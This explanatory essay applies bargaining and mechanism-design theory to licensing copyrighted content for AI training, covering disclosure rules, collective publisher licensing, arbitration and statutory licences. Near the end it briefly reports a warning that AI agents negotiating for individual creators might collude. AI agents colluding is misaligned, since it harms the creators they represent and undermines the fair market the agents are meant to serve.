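Each side writes down a price in secret. If the developer's bid is at least as high as the owner's asking price, they sign at the midpoint. If both wrote honest prices, they would make every worthwhile deal, but the owner can do better by asking for a bit more and the developer by bidding a bit less. In the standard solution, an owner who would lose $400,000 asks for about $517,000, and a developer who would gain $600,000 bids about $483,000. They don't sign, although a licence would have given them $200,000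 to share. They sign only when the developer's gain exceeds the owner's loss by at least $250,000, which happens 28 percent of the time.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure does better in this example, unless somebody else adds money. This one captures 84 percent of the possible gains. Their general theorem applies when:

- each side privately knows its own value, which reveals nothing about the other side's;
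- the ranges of possible values overlap, so the parties can't be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile;
- both sides care only about their average payoff;
- either side can walk away, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

Under these conditions, no procedure produces a deal every time one is worthwhile and only then.

The subsidy is essential. Suppose both sides report their values to a neutral agency, which approves the licence if the reported gain exceeds the reported cost. The developer then pays the agency the owner's reported cost, and the agency pays the owner the developer's reported gain. Neither side can improve its price by lying, so both may as well be honest. But in the example the developer pays $400,000 and the owner receives $600,000, so the agency has to supply the other $200,000. The theorem shows that no cleverer scheme removes the shortfall.

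The problem disappears if the owner's highest possible cost is below the developer's lowest possible gain. For example, if everybody knows that the owner's cost is at most $400,000 and the developer's gain is at least $600,000, both are sure to benefit from a fixed price of $500,000. They can agree to it without knowing each other's exact values.

### Can a procedure always prevent a fight?

Fighting is costly, so two sides with a common prior know that some settlement is better for both. The theorem about trade therefore doesn't rule out a procedure that always keeps the peace. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay ask when such a procedure exists. They require only that either side can use what it learned in the talks to decide whether to reject the final terms and fight.

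Their results cover any sequence of offers, threats or arbitration because of the revelation principle. Under this principle, the parties could reach any outcome of a complicated procedure through a simple one in which each reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind keeps the peace, no complicated one does either.

How to make contracting more likely depends on what the parties are unsure about. Suppose both sides accept that a $10 million claim has an even chance of winning, but neither knows the other's trial costs. Both do better settling for $5 million than going to trial, whatever those costs are, so neither has to reveal anything.

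However, Fey and Ramsay show that if the costs of fighting could be as low as zero, any procedure that always prevents a fight must give each side the same average terms whatever its costs. If low-cost parties got better terms, everyone would claim to have low costs, and with no risk of a fight, nothing would deter them from lying. A party with low costs may therefore prefer a procedure that risks a fight.

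Uncertainty about the odds is harder to deal with. The strongest possible claimant has an average chance of winning across all the defendants it might face, and the strongest possible defendant has an average chance of losing across all the claimants it might face. If the first exceeds the second by more than the total cost of fighting, as a share of the stakes, every procedure leads to some fights. The strongest parties won't accept less than they expect from fighting, and weaker ones will pose as strong to get the same terms, but the stakes aren't large enough to give both sides those terms.

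In the earlier example of Bebchuk's model, the defendant's chance of losing ranged from 20 to 80 percent and averaged 50. On a claim of 100, the threshold is 50 − 20 = 30. The total cost of a trial was 30, which just meets the threshold, so a peaceful procedure exists. A fixed settlement of 35 equals both what the claimant expects from a trial and the most the strongest defendant would pay. Half the defendants still went to trial because the claimant chose the terms and did better on average by demanding more.

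A claimant who can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand would settle with every defendant only if trial costs reached 60. If costs are between 30 and 60, a different bargaining procedure can prevent every trial, although the claimant would have to accept less. If costs are below 30, preventing every trial requires money from a third party. If a trial cost 20, the claimant would want at least 40 and the strongest defendant would pay at most 30, so the subsidy would have to be 10. Fey and Ramsay have in mind a superpower or an international organisation providing the subsidy. In copyright, a government compensation fund could provide it.

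All of this assumes a common prior. If a rights holder and a developer have read the same rulings, but the rights holder puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and the developer puts it at 30 percent, there is no private information for a procedure to reveal. The rights holder still wants at least $6 million and the developer will still pay only $4 million, so no proposal is acceptable to both, including a neutral one of $5 million.

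### What a mediator adds

A mediator can't impose terms but can hear each side in confidence. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows why that confidentiality matters.

Suppose two sides dispute a good worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, equally strong sides have even chances, and fighting costs each side 0.12. On average, a strong side wins with probability 0.65 and a weak side with probability 0.35. The total cost of fighting is 0.24, which is below the threshold of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, so no procedure can remove all risk of a fight.

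If both sides announced their strength openly, a strong side would know when it faced a weak one and would refuse anything below 0.68. Terms that good would tempt weak sides to pose as strong. Talks between two sides claiming to be strong would have to break down six times in seven to deter this bluffing, and the overall risk of a fight would be 21 percent.

A mediator can do better by following these rules:

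- If both sides are weak, it proposes an equal split.
- If one is strong and the other weak, it proposes 0.68 for the strong side seven times in nine, and an equal split otherwise.
- If both are strong, it proposes an equal split one time in three, and otherwise gives up.

A strong side that hears "half each" can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. There is a 40 percent chance that the opponent is weak, so a fight is worth 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.5, the same as the offer, and the strong side may as well accept. The risk of a fight falls to 17 percent. An arbitrator who could enforce decisions would do no better here, and Hörner and colleagues find that this holds throughout their model.

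The mediator has to keep secrets and abandon some talks even when it knows a deal exists. If it always kept trying, weak parties would have no reason to admit their weakness. Both requirements are hard for a mediator to meet, because its job is to get agreements.

### Telling rights holders what developers used

Disclosure rules could reduce private information about where the developer got its copies and how many works it copied, both of which matter in court. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

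Under the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used. For material that their own software collected from the web, they list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. They don't have to list individual works. They report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

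A national newspaper could probably find its website in such a summary. A novelist could learn something if the developer named a dataset of books, but would learn little from a general description of private data. Jurcys and Fenwick report a concern that transparency rules mainly help major rights holders enforce their rights and leave individual creators out of licensing.

Vague disclosure can even make a trial more likely. In the earlier example of a developer that might have used a pirate library, the rights holder should demand $9 million instead of $4 million if it thinks the chance of piracy is above 29 percent. A summary that raised its estimate from 20 to 40 percent would lead it to demand $9 million, and a developer that had bought its books would refuse and go to trial. If the summary named the source of the books, the two sides could settle whether the developer had bought or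 pirated them.

Developers object that a detailed list would give away trade secrets, since rivals could see which sources were worth having. To protect such secrets, the Act calls for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed. As a compromise, a neutral body could compare a rights holder's catalogue with the developer's records and report only the matches.

Even full disclosure can leave the main disagreement unresolved. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, interviewed Karen Rønde, who runs a group that bargains for almost the whole Danish news industry. She said that OpenAI and Google, which makes Gemini, did not dispute having trained on Danish publishers' content, "but they will not pay for it". The group has since sued OpenAI. Listing the articles used would not resolve their disagreement about whether training requires payment.

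### Agreeing on what the data is worth

Shared tests could make contracting more likely by bringing the parties' estimates of value closer together. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that people who produce information need reasonable estimates of its value to judge whether an offer is good. They want researchers to improve methods for measuring what particular data contributes to a model. A public laboratory could publish the results, as agriculture departments publish crop prices.

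Such estimates don't have to be exact to help. In the first example, the owner's cost and the developer's gain could each be anything up to $1 million. Tests that put the cost below $400,000 and the gain above $600,000 would make the $500,000 price safe for both.

They would help less in a lawsuit over past copying, because US courts can award statutory damages that don't depend on how useful a book was. The parties could also accept the same test results but disagree about what to pay for, as with the ten interchangeable archives.

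Parties can also share revenue, so that they don't have to agree on a forecast. Suppose an owner thinks a new product will earn $20 million and the developer thinks it will earn $4 million. They may never agree on a fixed fee, but if the owner gets half the revenue, the owner expects $10 million and the developer expects to pay $2 million. ProRata, a company that builds AI search tools for publishers' websites, shares half its advertising revenue with the publishers whose content appears in the answers, according to the Reuters Institute. It had signed up more than 200 partners with almost 1,500 publications. Revenue sharing suits retrieval better than training, where each publisher's contribution is harder to trace.

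### Bargaining as a group

Vincent and colleagues also argue for collective bargaining. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. They propose that journalists, researchers and artists form joint ventures to negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting.

In the model, a group lowers the cost of contracting and raises the cost of refusal, as it would for the owners of the ten interchangeable archives. This works only if the developer can't take the archives without a deal, so Vincent and colleagues also advise producers to block unlicensed training on their work.

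Publishers have tried several versions. The loosest is SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, which the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched in February 2026. More than 40 members joined in October, including the *New York Times*, the *Atlantic* and the *Economist* (Tobitt 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Tobitt's own outlet, Press Gazette, joined too. SPUR is developing common technical standards and a licensing framework, but its members still make their own deals. It could save them some legal work without making it more costly for a developer to refuse one of them.

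The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit, goes further by offering one licence that covers more than 3,000 media brands and publishers (久遠, 2026, *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*). Yahoo became its first commercial customer in November 2026 and will pay publishers when its AI answer service, Yahoo Scout, uses their content (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). The payment depends on how the product uses the material, so checking a fact might earn a publisher less than displaying detailed election results with a credit (excerpt in Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

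The consultancy Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing could be worth 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue, as 久遠 reports. One customer, Yahoo, is very little evidence for a market of that size. Yahoo is also paying for content used in AI answers, so its deal doesn't show whether developers would buy a collective licence for training.

Denmark has the strictest version. Its publishers' group, which includes the public broadcaster, negotiates as a single seller. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines over the snippets they display, though it still disagrees with Google about the final price. It has no deal with most major AI companies. A former Google executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one licence per country, usually with the largest publisher. Danish publishers have stopped OpenAI from choosing one of them,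 but as a result OpenAI has so far paid none of them.

Groups may also charge too much, because they can earn more from fewer deals at a higher price. Suppose developers' gains from a collection are spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and licensing it costs the members nothing. The most profitable single price is $50 million, and at that price half the developers don't buy a license. Competing owners would have charged almost nothing and licensed to nearly everyone.

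Competition law exists partly to stop sellers from fixing prices together, so producers may be afraid to form bargaining groups. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators either to confirm that these groups are legal or to exempt them. They concede in a footnote that collective action could go too far and create a cartel. Jurcys and Fenwick suggest cutting bargaining costs by letting AI agents negotiate for individual creators instead, but they warn that the agents might also collude.

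### Strong rights can fail too

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) find in *Market Design for AI* that giving every creator a clear right to refuse would not be enough to make groups unnecessary. In their model, creators choose how much effort to put into their work, and a single developer buys from all of them. Even with no bargaining costs, the quality of the combined content is exactly half of what would be best for society.

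A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of quality is worth 10 to the developer, and producing k units costs a creator k²/2. The ideal is 10 units, where one more would cost as much as it is worth. If the developer pays a price p per unit, the creator produces p units, so the developer earns (10 − p) × p. The developer earns the most at a price of 5, but the creator then produces only 5 units.

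Here the whole loss arises because the developer is the only buyer. Farboodi and colleagues also emphasise that creators' works overlap. Someone who sells an article on a topic is partly selling what is in similar articles, which lowers the price of those too. The most original creators suffer most in the model. The quality of their work falls by almost half compared with the ideal, while the quality of conventional work hardly changes.

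The parties in this model always reach a deal, but the prices are too low to support good work, so more contracting wouldn't solve the problem. Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that sets a minimum price, charges developers a large fixed fee for access and a small fee for each use, and pays a bonus for originality. They describe parts of the analysis, especially this proposal, as preliminary. The model leaves out competition among developers for content and authors' option of selling to readers. Google could pay a large fixed fee much more easily than a startup could. The intermediary's members who write conventional material might also vote to abolish the bonus.

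### Letting the law or an arbitrator set the price

A statutory licence allows anyone to use a work for a fee set by law or by a tribunal, so the developer doesn't have to find and negotiate with each owner. Disagreement about fair use also stops mattering for the uses the licence covers, because those uses are legal as long as the developer pays. The parties can still fight about the fee, but they do so in one proceeding instead of thousands of negotiations.

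Final-offer arbitration gives the parties longer to set the price themselves. If they can't agree, each proposes a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Suppose the price the arbitrator considers fair is equally likely to be anywhere from $4 million to $6 million, and the arbitrator chooses the closer proposal. The developer proposes $4 million. If the rights holder asks for $6 million, it wins half the time and averages $5 million. If it asks for $7 million, it wins only a quarter of the time and averages $4.75 million. The more extreme demand gets the rights holder less on average, whereas an arbitrator who splits the difference encourages extreme demands.

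Both methods have a record outside AI.

| Where | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US recordings of songs, from 1909 | Once a song has been released, others can record it for a statutory fee | The fee stayed at 2 cents a copy until 1978 |
| US song streaming, 2018 to 2022 | A panel of judges sets the royalty | The rates were not final until 2023 |
| US baseball salaries, from 1974 | Final-offer arbitration | Most disputes settle before the hearing |
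| Australian news, from 2021 | The government can order platforms into bargaining, with final-offer arbitration if it fails | Google and Meta signed more than 30 deals before any order, but Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals |
| Canadian news, from 2023 | Bargaining with final-offer arbitration | Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news |

Consumer prices rose more than sixfold while the fee for songs did not change, so a statutory licence can keep transactions going at a price few sellers would choose. The Australian and Canadian results suggest that the threat of arbitration can produce deals quickly, but only when the buyer wants the product. Meta could do without news, and a developer might likewise drop a country's newspapers from its products instead of paying for them.

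Contracting also requires a credible threat. The Danish group has tried mediation or arbitration with companies including Meta, TikTok and OpenAI, but Rønde told the Reuters Institute that many companies choose not to take part. An arbitrator can set a price, but a developer that thinks it owes nothing has no reason to agree to arbitration.

Rights holders' main objection to a statutory licence is that they could no longer say no. A narrower proposal from legal scholarship is a fallback licence, which would offer standard terms to publishers who wanted them and let the others opt out. It would be justified only if three things were true of the content:

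1. It is demonstrably valuable for training.
2. Its producer would rationally withdraw it from public access without payment.
3. Voluntary licensing fails because negotiation costs too much or the parties can't overcome other obstacles to bargaining.

A specialist forum for sound engineers might pass the test because its archive is hard to replace, its income is small, and no developer is likely to negotiate with every such forum. The *New York Times* would fail because it has other income and can negotiate for itself. Since the test excludes the rights holders behind some of the largest lawsuits, a fallback licence would do little to end the existing fights, but it could create deals where there are now none.

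The fee would be hard to set. If it were too low, publishers would withdraw their content anyway, and if it were too high, developers would go without it. Some sites that are now open might also put up barriers to qualify for payment.

### Would clearer rules suit developers?

A clear rule on fair use would reduce the disagreement about who would win in court, whichever side it favoured. In the example of the $10 million claim, where a trial costs each side $1 million, the rights holder would have no reason to sue if the law plainly allowed the copying. If the law plainly forbade it, the parties would settle for between $9 million and $11 million. Either rule would prevent a trial, but only a rule against copying would make developers pay for permission to train.

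US politicians disagree about which side the rules should favor. Jurcys and Fenwick describe a bipartisan Senate bill that would make developers liable unless they had explicit consent. In March 2026, the White House took the view that training is fair use, but it wanted to leave the question to the courts and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing. Rights holders and developers may both want clear rules but still spend years fighting over what those rules should be.

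Arguably, most developers would gain even from stricter rules, because they too sell information that others can copy. Vincent and colleagues point out that AI companies train on the output of their rivals' leading models, just as they train on other people's writing. Suppose stricter rules would cost a developer $1 billion a year in licences, and it currently loses $1.5 billion a year in sales to cheaper models trained on its output. The developer would gain overall if the same rules prevented more than two thirds of that loss. The exception is a company that expects to dominate the market anyway, since it has less to fear from imitators.

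The weak point is the assumption that developers must accept both kinds of protection together. Several already use their terms of service to forbid customers from training a competing model on their model's output, while arguing in court that they may train on books and articles without permission. A developer that can protect its model's output without accepting protection for books and articles has little reason to support both.
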